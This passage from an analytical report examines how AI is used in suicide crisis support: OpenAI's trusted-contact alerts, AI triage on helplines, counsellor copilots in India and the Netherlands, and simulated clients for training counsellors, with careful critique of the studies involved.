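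3. Automated monitoring looks for messages that suggest a serious risk of suicide. If it flags a conversation for review, ChatGPT first warns the user that OpenAI may alert the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the conversation and decides whether the concern is serious. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.
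5. If the reviewers decide that it is, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It gives the user's name, states that they discussed suicide in a potentially worrying way, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no part of the conversation.

No alert goes out until a human reviewer has approved it. This should reduce false alarms, which could embarrass the user and teach the contact to ignore later messages. But review also delays the alert, and even an hour, though quick for a review team, is a long time when someone has already decided to act. OpenAI warns that the feature is not an emergency service.

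The handover also passes on little information. At NEDA's old helpline, an associate could take over a volunteer's conversation and read what the caller had written. A trusted contact starts a new conversation knowing only that suicide came up, and has to do the most difficult part with the least information. There is a good reason to withhold the details, because people may stop confiding in a chatbot that passes their words to their family.

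The feature can only help people who have switched it on. When NPR investigated in September 2026, its reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a notice about it. A producer who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. She asked the chatbot's voice mode about it, which at first replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

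The specialists NPR consulted saw some value in it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple, though she thought they would be harder for someone very upset. People in her organisation's focus groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts, had asked for something they could set up while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure that others would use it. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and naming a contact means asking to burden someone. Rottenberg, who told nobody close to her, might never have named one.

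Raine was too young for the feature. For teenagers, OpenAI instead offers parental controls, which can alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's if there are signs of acute distress.

### Who takes on the emotional work

When a chatbot holds the first conversation with a person in crisis, a counsellor does not have to. Other people then encounter that person's distress, including some who have never thought of themselves as carers.

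The reviewers have the most concentrated exposure. They read conversations that software has selected for signs of suicide, so nearly every case is distressing. As OpenAI describes the process, they don't speak to the user, and it includes no step for telling them whether the person was all right. They therefore risk secondary traumatic stress with little prospect of the thanks and recoveries that rewarded the peer supporters in Singapore. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the team's size or caseload. If the reviewers had to read conversations from 1% of the million or so users who discuss suicide each week, they would have to read about 10,000 a week, or about 60 an hour, day and night.

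OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises relatives and friends to ask plainly whether the person is thinking of ending their life, find out how urgent the danger is, offer to call a crisis line together and arrange when to talk again. This is sound advice, and close to what crisis lines train their volunteers to do. The page also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. A mother who receives the alert at night may find that hard to accept because, unlike a crisis line volunteer, she can't hand the case to a supervisor or stop when a shift ends.

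Better referral by chatbots could add to crisis counsellors' strain even as it helps the people referred. If a fifth of the million weekly users live in the United States, and one in ten of those follows a suggestion to contact 988, the service would receive 20,000 more contacts a week, an increase of 16%, when most of its centres already report being understaffed. The one-fifth and one-in-ten figures are guesses. If chatbots also handled the milder cases, counsellors would see a higher proportion of serious ones.

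Testing chatbots for crisis use is also emotionally demanding. The clinicians who wrote the DistressBench conversations spent long periods imagining suicidal users, which Rein and colleagues acknowledge as sustained exposure to distressing material. Contributors could turn down tasks without penalty and had access to support, but the paper doesn't report how the work affected them.

### When an AI answers the helpline first

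A helpline could put an AI in front of its own counsellors and control the handover between them. *When AI Listens First* (2026) examines the consequences with a queueing model, a mathematical description of people waiting for a service with limited capacity. In the model, every caller first talks to an AI, which judges who is at risk, gives emotional support, and passes some callers to counsellors. Counsellors are scarce, so callers may have to wait, and those who wait too long hang up.

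The main result is that improving an AI's triage or support doesn't always improve a helpline's outcomes once queues and hang-ups are taken into account. The model also implies that, under mild conditions, a developer should put all available effort into either triage or support, depending on how effective each is and how much one reinforces the other.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A helpline gets 100 callers an hour, of whom 20 are at high risk. Counsellors take calls in no particular order, and anyone they can't reach within the hour hangs up. One AI passes 90% of the high-risk callers and 20% of the others to counsellors, while a more cautious version passes on 95% and 65%.

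| Calls counsellors can take per hour | Who answers first | Callers passed on (high-risk + other) | High-risk callers who reach a counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Counsellors | 20 + 80 | 8 |
| 40 | AI | 18 + 16 | 18 |
| 40 | More cautious AI | 19 + 52 | about 11 |
| 95 | Counsellors | 20 + 80 | 19 |
| 95 | AI | 18 + 16 | 18 |

At 40 calls an hour, the helpline without AI answers only 40% of its callers, and so 8 of the 20 at high risk. The AI more than doubles that number by clearing the queue. It wrongly keeps two high-risk callers instead of handing them over to a person, but without it, twelve would have hung up.

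The more cautious AI catches one more high-risk caller, but far fewer high-risk callers reach a counsellor. It passes on 71 people and counsellors can take only 40, so each has a 56% chance of an answer, and on average about 10.7 of the 19 high-risk callers get one (19 × 40/71). A helpline that responded to a missed case by setting its AI to escalate more readily could therefore reach fewer people at risk, unless it also hired counsellors.

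In the well-staffed helpline, the AI makes the outcome slightly worse, because counsellors were already reaching 95% of high-risk callers and the AI detects only 90%. As long as counsellors can take everyone the AI passes on, it helps high-risk callers only if the share of them it detects is greater than the share of calls the helpline was already answering. A manager who judged the AI by waiting times would wrongly conclude that it had helped. Waits would fall almost to nothing, since counsellors with room for 95 calls would get 34, but one more high-risk caller would go without a counsellor every hour.

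A warmer AI can also reduce the number of high-risk callers who reach a counsellor. Suppose the cautious AI is so wooden that half of the lower-risk callers and a tenth of the high-risk callers it would pass on hang up first. It then passes on about 43 callers, and counsellors reach roughly 16 of those at high risk. If the AI were pleasant enough that nobody hung up, the queue would be longer and that number would fall back to 11. Warmth could also have the opposite effect, if the AI comforted lower-risk callers so well that they no longer needed a counsellor. Only data from the helpline could show which effect was stronger, so *When AI Listens First* advises helplines to measure such quantities before they introduce an AI.

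In the example, a high-risk caller reaching a counsellor counts as a success, and for the caller it probably is. But the AI also increases the number of high-risk calls the counsellors take, from 8 out of 40 calls an hour to 18 out of 34.

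## AI-suggested replies for crisis counsellors in India and the Netherlands

A crisis line can also keep a counsellor in every conversation and use AI only to suggest what to write. Two helplines have tried this in live chats. The Vandrevala Foundation, which runs a free helpline in India, gave its WhatsApp counsellors a copilot that drafts complete replies. 113 Suicide Prevention, the national suicide prevention line in the Netherlands, gave some counsellors a tool that showed how colleagues had replied at similar moments in earlier chats. The Indian counsellors reported less stress, but nobody compared them with colleagues who had no copilot. The Dutch line tested its tool in a small randomised trial and found that it did not make counsellors more confident.

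Peer-support services had already tested similar ideas. The University of Washington's *With HAILEY, researchers demonstrate how AI can lend a helping hand* (2023) describes a program that comments on a peer supporter's reply and suggests how to make it more empathic. In a randomised trial with 300 supporters from the online platform TalkLife, those who got suggestions wrote replies that scored about a fifth higher on an automatic measure of empathy. The researchers ran the trial outside the platform to keep its users safe. In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the peer-support service Koko, announced that Koko had let supporters send replies drafted by GPT-3, an early large language model. Morris wrote that recipients rated these replies above purely human ones, but that the replies stopped working once people learned a machine had helped. Koko withdrew the feature.

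### How the Vandrevala copilot works

*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studies the first months of the copilot, which went live on 8 March 2025. A counsellor can request a draft reply at any point in a chat. The copilot writes one that follows the helpline's training guidelines and displays it in a separate panel. The counsellor then sends the draft unchanged, edits it, or discards it and writes their own. Managers encourage counsellors to use the copilot but don't require it.

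The helpline offered the tool to more than 200 counsellors, who have used it for over a million messages in more than 200,000 conversations. Among the 28 counsellors the researchers interviewed or observed, several had requested fewer than 100 drafts by March 2026, while two had requested more than 10,000. One of those two was a volunteer with less than six months' experience.

The researchers interviewed 20 counsellors, watched eight sessions of live work, ran a survey, and compared the copilot's drafts with the messages that counsellors sent. The survey went out in April and May 2025 to the 69 counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, and 56 answered. The responses cover only the first 12 weeks or so and exclude anyone who tried the copilot but gave up within a month. The helpline's leadership helped recruit participants, which may have discouraged some from being critical.

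### What the counsellors reported

All but one of the 56 respondents called the copilot helpful. The table gives the percentage who agreed with other statements about it, by length of counselling experience.

| Statement | All (56) | Under 6 months (20) | 6–12 months (13) | 1–3 years (16) | Over 3 years (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has reduced my stress in crisis conversations | 78.6% | 85.0% | 69.2% | 87.5% | 57.1% |
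| It makes me more efficient | 80.4% | 85.0% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 85.7% |
| It has enhanced my counselling skills | 69.6% | 75.0% | 76.9% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| It helps me to ensure clients' physical safety | 67.9% | 45.0% | 84.6% | 75.0% | 85.7% |
| Using it fits my approach to counselling | 53.6% | 65.0% | 46.2% | 43.8% | 57.1% |

The groups are small, and in the last column a single person makes a difference of 14 percentage points.

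Much of the relief seems to come from help with wording. Of the respondents, 83.9% agreed that the copilot helped them to structure and frame their sentences. One interviewee, who called the work "extremely emotionally exhausting" and had to pause while describing it, said that the copilot "gives a moment to think" and moves some of the emotional load from the counsellor to the AI. Another, who tended to speed up and forget to be empathic, found the drafts a useful reminder. Such a tool could reduce the kind of emotional labour described by the Singapore volunteer who went over every word three or four times.

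However, counsellors still read every account of abuse and every suicide plan, and may end up reading more of them. They told Pham's team that they could take on more cases and manage simultaneous chats better, but the team doesn't report whether caseloads changed.

The copilot can also draw attention to details that a counsellor might miss. One counsellor said that it had flagged the absence of a client's husband, which changed how the counsellor saw the whole case. Another called it "a nice protective shield" after it pointed to a difficult relationship with a mother. Respondents disagreed about its value in the most dangerous conversations, with 19.6% saying it helped most in cases of suicide and self-harm and 14.3% saying it helped least in those cases.

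Workload may explain part of that disagreement. A counsellor with over three years' experience, who often handled three clients at once, valued the additional safety checks the copilot suggested. A newcomer who saw one client at a time preferred to concentrate on the person at risk, and thought writing a reply was better than waiting for a draft. If these two counsellors are typical, the copilot is most useful to those handling several chats at once, and some of the stress it relieves comes from a workload the helpline sets. Giving counsellors fewer simultaneous chats might relieve the same stress, but clients might wait longer.

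### Worries about skill and authenticity

In interviews, 55% of counsellors expressed concern about losing skill and 90% about authenticity, compared with 5.4% and 10.7% in the survey. The figures differ partly because survey respondents volunteered these worries in open-ended answers, whereas an interviewer had 30 to 60 minutes to explore them. The researchers also deliberately interviewed some counsellors who didn't use the copilot.

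The interview percentages are also generous, because three people coded each transcript and a theme counted if any one of them had marked it. For example, 65% of interviewees were coded as editing drafts always or usually, 50% sometimes and 35% rarely, which adds up to 150%. The 55% and 90% therefore show how often a subject came up, rather than how many counsellors held a firm opinion.

Coders found accounts of improved skill in 85% of interviews, so at least 40% of interviewees must have described both gains in skill and worries about it. One volunteer feared that relying on drafts would leave them unprepared for the move from chat to telephone calls. Another refused to use the copilot because they wanted to learn crisis counselling themselves. Both were in their first six months and worried about never acquiring a skill. The survey can't show whether they were right, because someone who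 writes better messages with a copilot may sincerely report better skills without being able to write those messages alone. Researchers have measured a loss of unaided skill among doctors.

The concern about authenticity involves both the client and the counsellor's own feelings. "They're still not my sentences," said one interviewee, who was unsure of having been completely authentic. In Hochschild's terms, sending a warm sentence that one neither wrote nor felt resembles surface acting. A copilot could reduce the effort of finding kind words while widening the gap between what a counsellor feels and what they express. It might also make a client's thanks less rewarding. Pham and colleagues measured neither effect.

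### What counsellors changed in the drafts

Comparing the drafts with the sent messages gives more direct evidence of how counsellors used the copilot. The researchers started with 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent between March and October 2025. They excluded messages where the counsellor had rejected the draft or sent it almost unchanged. They measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many sequences of words two texts share, and treated anything above 0.9 as unedited. These exclusions left 27,778 messages for analysis.

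The 70.5% set aside combines drafts that counsellors threw away with drafts that they sent almost word for word, so it is not an acceptance rate. The paper does not give the proportions. If counsellors rejected most of these drafts, they usually preferred to write their own replies. If they sent most of them nearly unchanged, the software was writing most of the replies in which counsellors used it, and the risks of automation bias and deskilling would be much greater. According to the abstract, counsellors "frequently accepted copilot suggestions", but these figures are not enough to confirm that.

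A language model, GPT-4.1, sorted the 27,778 edits into types, and a message could have more than one.

| Type of edit | Share of edited messages |
|---|---|
| Removed a question | 55.0% |
| Removed a statement of empathy | 33.5% |
| Changed a question | 25.7% |
| Made the message more specific | 16.5% |
| Added a statement of empathy | 7.5% |

One sample draft acknowledged how overwhelming it must be to feel blamed all the time, then asked what the client would like to talk about next. The edited version dropped the question and ended with an offer to listen. In live sessions, the researchers saw some counsellors remove or soften early questions to build rapport and let the client lead. Interviewees also complained that the copilot steered towards solutions. One said it moved on to coping mechanisms "way too soon". General chatbots did better at compassion than at de-escalation in the DistressBench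 test, and these counsellors seem to have been correcting a similar weakness in the copilot.

More surprisingly, counsellors removed sympathetic statements more than four times as often as they added them, even though the copilot's empathic replies were the benefit they most often volunteered in the survey. Both findings make sense if the copilot puts sympathy into almost every draft. A tired counsellor who has forgotten to express sympathy can keep it, while one who has just done so in the last two messages will want to cut it. Repetition was the most common complaint, made by 23.2% of respondents. A phrase that is touching once may sound mechanical by the fifth time, so studies in which raters judge single replies for compassion can't detect this problem.

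The edited messages also show that counsellors were often paying attention. Average BLEU scores were around 0.5 for the main types of edit, which means counsellors had rewritten the drafts extensively. The copilot therefore saved less effort in these messages than one would expect from the number of drafts requested.

### What the evidence leaves out

Nobody gave the Vandrevala counsellors a burnout questionnaire before and after the copilot arrived, or tested how well they counselled without it after months of use. Pham and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether clients felt better, stayed in the conversation or were satisfied with it. The 78.6% who reported less stress agreed with a single statement, "Using the Co-Pilot has reduced my stress levels during crisis conversations". Their answers are good evidence that established users liked the tool and felt that it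 helped, but not that fewer counsellors will burn out or resign.

Pham and colleagues state that earlier work at the same helpline found that a copilot improved counselling quality on 23 measures. That would be important evidence about clients, but they give no reference, and no published report of the work is easy to find. Without a report, readers can't know who judged quality, whether the judges knew which messages involved AI, or whether the helpline assigned counsellors to the copilot at random. If better counsellors were keener to use the copilot, all 23 measures could have favoured it even if it had no effect.

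Some of the researchers also have commercial interests in the field. Akshay Swaminathan, a joint first author and the corresponding author, works for Benchmark Health and owns shares in it, Daybreak Health and Cerebral. Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* describes his earlier work on a crisis-detection system that used patient messages from Cerebral. Another author works for the Vandrevala Foundation. The disclosure doesn't link any of the companies to the copilot, and the paper reports plenty of criticism of the tool. But people with a stake in such tools helped decide what to measure, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

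### When clients ask whether they are talking to an AI

Clients sometimes suspect that a counsellor is an AI when no AI is involved. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied 75,777 conversations that counsellors held without AI assistance on the Vandrevala WhatsApp line between 31 May 2024 and 31 March 2025. They used a language model to identify 1,157 conversations (1.5%) in which the client suspected AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. The copilot arrived that month, so the March figure depends on the helpline having correctly excluded conversations in which counsellors used it.

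Nearly half of the suspicions had no clear trigger. For the rest, the most likely causes were unanswered questions, repetitive or impersonal replies, and long delays. A human counsellor following a safety script in several chats at once could easily do all of these. Some clients may also have been reacting to the automated messages that open many conversations. Outside India, young adults with suicidal thoughts also complained about robotic counselling on crisis text lines in interviews for *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*.

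Of the 1,157 suspicious clients, 250 (21.5%) said outright that they wanted a human, two said they would prefer an AI, and more than three-quarters expressed no clear preference. This result gives fairly thin support to the argument Pham and colleagues base on it, that crisis lines may always need a human in the loop. The 250 clients account for only 0.3% of all the conversations, and everyone in the study had chosen a helpline with human counsellors. People who would rather confide in an AI can already use ChatGPT. The finding does show that some clients care a great deal about who is answering, and a helpline that promises them a person should provide one.

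Counsellors usually reassured the client that they were human. In 182 cases they steered the conversation back to the client's problem without addressing the question. Clients reacted very differently to the two approaches.

| Client's reaction | After reassurance (975) | After redirection (182) |
|---|---|---|
| Became less suspicious | 54.8% | 0% |
| Moved on | 27.6% | 47.8% |
| Continued to press | 13.2% | 16.5% |
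| Ended the conversation | 3.4% | 31.3% |
| Became hostile | 1.0% | 4.4% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that reassurance achieved "markedly better outcomes". Reassurance probably helps, but the comparison exaggerates how much. In 133 of the 182 redirected conversations, the counsellor had already failed to answer the client's questions, so many of those clients had a reason to be annoyed before they asked about AI. Ignoring the question about AI may also have counted as a failure to answer. People who checked a sample of the conversations agreed only moderately on how clients had reacted. Still, answering a frightened person's direct question takes little effort, so even a much smaller effect would justify it.

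The reassurance in this study was also true. One counsellor wrote "I assure you; this is not ai!" A colleague who had just sent an AI draft could not honestly say the same. Seventy per cent of Pham's interviewees said they used the copilot less after a client had questioned whether they were human. Suspicion can therefore reduce the relief the copilot provides, because the counsellor goes back to writing alone when the client has become harder to reach.

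It isn't known whether the copilot makes clients more suspicious. In the survey, 16.1% of counsellors mentioned clients asking about AI, but this can't be compared with 1.5% of conversations, because each counsellor has many conversations. If 1.5% of clients ask, a counsellor who never uses AI has a 50% chance of being asked at least once in about 46 conversations. To measure the copilot's effect, the helpline would need to compare how often clients are suspicious in conversations with and without it, preferably by randomly assigning when counsellors can use it.

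### What counsellors should tell clients

A helpline could tell every client about the copilot at the start, tell only those who ask, or tell no one. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, argues that disclosure can lower trust but that concealment risks greater harm. Koko's experience is consistent with the claim that disclosure can lower trust. Shah and colleagues cite a similar finding that people rated messages less favourably when they suspected AI involvement, whether or not they were right.

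One reason to tell people about the copilot is that a crisis counsellor depends on being believed. Someone who discovers that their counsellor misled them may stop trusting the helpline, and perhaps other helplines too. But it is also reasonable not to announce the copilot at the start of every chat, because a person who is planning suicide may not want to read about software, and many counsellors will not use a draft in that conversation. These considerations favour a short explanation on the helpline's website and a truthful answer to anyone who asks. A counsellor could reply that they are a person, that they sometimes use software to suggest wording, and that they read and decide everything they send. Neither Vandrevala study tested such a reply, and Pham and colleagues don't report what the helpline now tells its clients.

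The answer is reassuring only if the counsellor really does those things. For *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, researchers interviewed volunteers at Shout, a crisis text line, about automating such support. One volunteer thought software could probably imitate warmth, but that the disingenuousness "would undercut it because it's not a human being". A copilot largely avoids this objection when the counsellor has chosen the words for a particular client, but the objection applies almost as strongly as it would to a chatbot when a counsellor with three open chats glances at a draft and approves it.

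### The Dutch trial of retrieved replies

113 Suicide Prevention designed its tool so that counsellors would have to put suggestions into their own words. Demand had grown quickly there too. The line's online chats passed 57,000 in 2018, according to *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*. In the later trial, reported in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues used a tool that only retrieved what human counsellors had written before.

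1. The researchers collected 3,816 chats that the people seeking help had rated positively, and removed names, places and other identifying details.
2. A language model trained on the helpline's conversations turned passages from these chats into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The database held 91,252 of them.
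3. When a counsellor asked for help, the tool made an embedding of the current conversation and compared it with those in the database. It used cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, and falls as they diverge.
4. The tool displayed the five closest matches, one at a time. For each, the counsellor saw three messages from the old chat and the reply that followed them.

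The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so a counsellor who liked a reply had to retype or rephrase it. Every suggestion had been written by a counsellor in an earlier chat that had gone well. This protected clients from harmful machine-written advice, but the old replies could not refer to the new client's circumstances. The tool worked best with short, common questions or remarks from clients and worst with long, personal accounts, which brought up equally long passages that took time to read.

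The researchers calculated that the trial needed 74 counsellors, but it got 48. Of the first 40 volunteers, 25 never returned a questionnaire. The helpline then recruited counsellors at the start of shifts, when a manager used a randomised list to assign each new participant to a group. Of the 48 counsellors, 27 had the tool and 21 did not. They rated the statement "I was able to handle difficult situations during this shift" from 1 to 10 after each shift, for up to ten shifts. The abstract reports ratings for 188 shifts, but the results section reports 167 questionnaires, 74 from counsellors with the tool and 93 from the others. The abstract's figure is probably the number of times counsellors used the tool, which was also 188.

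Average confidence was 7.54 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Working back from that p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of roughly 1.1 points to a gain of roughly 0.4. The trial was too small to exclude a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely. Confidence is only loosely related to strain, and the researchers did not measure stress, burnout or the effect on clients.

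Poor timing may have hidden any value the suggestions had. Two of the researchers examined the 180 uses with intact data. In 28, the counsellor consulted the tool during the greeting or goodbye. In another 88, the counsellor had already replied, the client was still writing, or the counsellor had asked the tool again before the conversation had changed. The other 64 uses came at a sensible moment. The tool offered something usable in 53 of these (83%), and counsellors adopted or borrowed from the suggestions in 36 of those 53. The researchers judged usefulness themselves, and they knew which suggestions came from their own tool.

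Salmi and colleagues suspect that counsellors were testing the tool or did not yet trust it. The counsellors had little time to get used to it, completing an average of only 2.7 questionnaires each. Some may also have looked up a colleague's answer after sending their own to learn something they could use with later clients.

Chats in which counsellors used the tool lasted 66 minutes on average, compared with 52 for the rest. The researchers took this as a sign that counsellors wanted support in difficult conversations, but it could also be because longer chats offer more opportunities to use the tool. Counsellors were no slower to reply when they used it, taking about 44 seconds compared with 47 when they didn't.

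### Full drafts or hints

A full draft gives the most relief to a counsellor who can't find the words, and even an exhausted counsellor can use it. A hint takes more effort to use because the counsellor has to read it, judge it and then write the reply, which may be why the Dutch counsellors made so little use of theirs. But a counsellor who works from hints keeps practising, and can truthfully tell a client that they wrote the reply themselves.

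Hints can also come after the counsellor has written something. *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* proposes software that checks a counsellor's message before it is sent and might prompt them to replace a closed question with an open one. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons for change, so the form of a question matters. TalkLife's supporters received similar comments on their replies. Newcomers seem more likely to learn from feedback on their own attempt than from a finished draft, although feedback does little to help a counsellor who doesn't know what to write.

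The Indian and Dutch results don't show which of the two designs is better. The Vandrevala copilot could write a reply to the current conversation, while the Dutch tool used an earlier kind of language model and could only search old conversations. A current model could give short hints that fit the client's situation, and counsellors might find those far more useful. The studies also measured different outcomes. In the Indian survey, people who had kept using the copilot reported whether they felt less stressed, while in the Dutch trial all participants, with or without the tool, reported how well they had coped. A survey of only the keenest Dutch users might have produced much more favourable results.

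Pham and colleagues doubt that asking counsellors to approve complete drafts is the best arrangement, because it may put efficiency ahead of their engagement with the client. They suggest limiting the number of drafts per conversation, allowing them only at certain stages, or offering separate parts, such as a sentence of empathy or a safety warning. A helpline could also give hints to newcomers who need practice and full drafts to experienced staff on a heavy night. Giving newcomers only hints might be unpopular, since they were among the survey respondents who most often reported relief from stress.

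They also propose sending clients who are willing to talk to an AI to an automated service and keeping the counsellors for people who want a human. With fewer chats, counsellors would have less need for speed, and the helpline could redesign the copilot to preserve their skills. But the remaining chats might be harder. In Shah and colleagues' data, suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of the conversations where a client suspected AI, compared with 16% of all conversations. Suspecting an AI isn't the same as insisting on a human, and the researchers may have coded the two sets of conversations differently. But if people who insist on a human are also at higher risk, counsellors would spend more of each shift with suicidal clients.

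## Practising on simulated callers, and how counsellors gain or lose skill

A copilot is used in real conversations, where a bad reply can hurt someone. AI can also help before that, in training, by playing a distressed caller while a trainee practises. Counsellors have long trained with role-play, but it takes up the time of the trainer or fellow trainee who plays the caller. A language model can play the part at any hour, and nobody is harmed if the trainee makes a mistake.

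### The first simulators

The Trevor Project, a US suicide prevention organisation for LGBTQ young people, was an early user of simulated texters. It introduced two in 2021: "Riley", an anxious and depressed teenager in North Carolina, and "Drew", who is in their early twenties and faces harassment in California. The Trevor Project (2021) reported that trainees did their first two role-plays with the simulator and later ones with staff, and that more than 1,000 counsellors had trained this way. It gave no measure of how well they counselled afterwards. Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis* describes how staff rated the simulator's realism and whether it met its learning objective, but these ratings don't assess the trainees.

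Two former Trevor Project staff founded ReflexAI in 2022 to offer similar simulators to other crisis lines, including centres that answer 988 calls. One of them, Sam Dorison, told Hepburn in an interview for *Flight Simulators for Mental Health* that the Trevor trainees had become more comfortable asking directly about suicide, and were better prepared by the time they reached role-plays with staff. That is plausible, but Dorison sells the product, and it takes a trial to show whether trainees improve.

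### Practice with and without feedback

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 94 novices in the United States and Britain. Most had studied psychology, social work, nursing or counselling, and all had less than a year's counselling experience. They used a training system called CARE, which has two parts.

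The simulated client is OpenAI's GPT-4o, following instructions that experienced counsellors helped to write. Each counsellor supplied a scenario based on clients they had met, along with rules for making the simulated client behave like a real person. For example, the client should meet encouraging words with hesitation and not be too good at recognising its own problems. The feedback comes from a smaller model that the researchers trained on examples of good supervision. According to Stanford HAI's *Using AI To Train Peer Counselors* (2024), GPT-4 drafted comments on 400 emotional support conversations, and experts edited them. After a trainee sends a reply, CARE points out what was good about it or what to improve, and can suggest a better version, but unlike a copilot it never writes the first attempt.

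Each participant talked to one simulated client for 10 minutes, practised on a second for 20 minutes, and talked to a third for 10 minutes. Only half received feedback during the practice. Software trained on experts' judgements then measured how often each person used certain skills in the first and last chats. The table shows the change in percentage points. A "reflection" means restating something the client has said, to show that the counsellor has understood.

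| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 (p = 0.001) |
| Good reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 (p = 0.32) |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 (p = 0.30) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 (p = 0.91) |

People who practised without feedback became less empathic, and feedback prevented this. The effect is large (d = 0.72): the average person with feedback had a more favourable change in empathy than about three-quarters of those without it. The paper also reports that feedback improved reflections and questions, but the evidence for this is weak. Neither gain differed reliably from the change in the group without feedback, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level after a standard correction for the 21 planned comparisons.

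Louie and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the decline. The simulated clients had instructions to resist advice, so both groups learned to give less of it. But the clients reacted in much the same way to warm and cold replies, so participants had no reason to keep being warm. The third client was also less forthcoming about feelings, which encouraged participants to ask more questions and show less empathy. That could explain part of the decline but not the gap between the groups, because both groups met the same client.

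Those who practised alone also became more confident in their listening skills, although their measured empathy fell. A crisis line that only asked its trainees whether the simulator had helped could therefore get a misleading answer.

The AI's feedback also had drawbacks. One participant, corrected on six replies out of seven, said it felt as if "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI", and worried about turning into a "generic text counselor". Another, who had experience with addiction, objected to being told repeatedly to show empathy in a case where they would have been calling child protection services. The second problem is more serious for a crisis line, because a reply that overlooks a danger is bad even if it is warm.

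The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether CARE is better than a textbook or a role-play with a colleague. The final test was with another simulated client, minutes after the practice, and none of the scenarios involved suicidal thoughts. It is still unknown whether the skill carries over to real people. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2026) found both similarities and differences in how novices counselled the two kinds of client, although its simulated clients ran on an older model.

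The evidence from medicine is somewhat better. Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, report that in their earlier randomised trial, practising with a simulated patient improved how participants talked about serious illness, as judged by human raters. In their new study, 59 clinicians and students scored higher with a second simulated patient than with the first, but there was no control group. Two-thirds found talking to the AI less stressful than talking to a person, which makes it a gentle way to start but perhaps poor preparation for the strain of real calls.

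### Feeling empathy and expressing it

A larger experiment suggests why practice without feedback achieves so little. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 members of the American public each held three short text conversations with an AI that played someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost their job or had a relative with cancer. The conversations produced 33,938 messages. Between conversations, one group received no help, a second watched short videos by a human coach, a third received personal comments from an AI coach, and a fourth had both.

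A language model rated six behaviours in each conversation. Three tend to make people feel heard: encouraging them to say more, validating their feelings and showing understanding. The other three are giving unrequested advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings. The overall score is the sum of the first three ratings minus the sum of the last three, so it can range from −12 to 12.

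People who described themselves as empathic scored no better than anyone else, and self-described empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in scores. Participants were also poor judges of their own conversations. When asked whether they had shown understanding, 87% said "quite a bit" or "very much", while the model rated 9% as having done so effectively. More lenient scoring would narrow that gap, but it would not explain why people who rated themselves highly did no better than people who didn't.

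Compared with no help, the AI coach raised the overall score by 0.98 of a standard deviation, or about 2.9 points. The videos raised it by 0.55 standard deviations and the combination by 1.26. A crisis line with no AI could therefore get over half of the coach's benefit from two videos that last 92 seconds in total.

The improvement is also less visible to a reader than "one standard deviation" suggests. When 150 people compared pairs of conversations, they tended to prefer the one with the higher score. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the post-coaching conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to these choices implies about 58% for a difference of 2.9 points. The coach taught the same six behaviours that the model scored, so some of the gain may come from learning what was scored rather than from a broader improvement in skill. But participants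 didn't simply copy the coach. They used one of its recommended phrases in full in only 1.3% of conversations, and their messages looked no more machine-written than those of people without a coach.

The result also bears on emotional labour. If most people already feel sympathy but lack the words for it, coaching helps them show what they feel rather than engage in surface acting. Like a copilot, coaching could spare counsellors some effort in finding the right words, but they would keep the ability when the software was switched off. Neither experiment shows that better-trained counsellors suffer less, because Kumar and colleagues did not measure strain, and Louie and colleagues asked only how demanding and frustrating each chat had been.

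### Do counsellors learn from conversations that go badly?

Most volunteer counsellors have no coach and limited supervision, so they have to learn largely from the conversations themselves. In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) studied this learning at Crisis Text Line, a free text-message service, using more than 1.5 million conversations from January 2015 to October 2020. The service assigns people to counsellors at random, so easier cases don't explain why some counsellors get better results.

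The researchers looked at counsellors with at least 125 conversations and compared their first 50 with their latest 50. A language model scored how each conversation ended, from 1 (for example, the person left abruptly) to 5 (the person felt calmer and supported). Counsellors improved on average, but 36% did not improve. Some of those may have been unlucky, because 50 conversations is a small sample.

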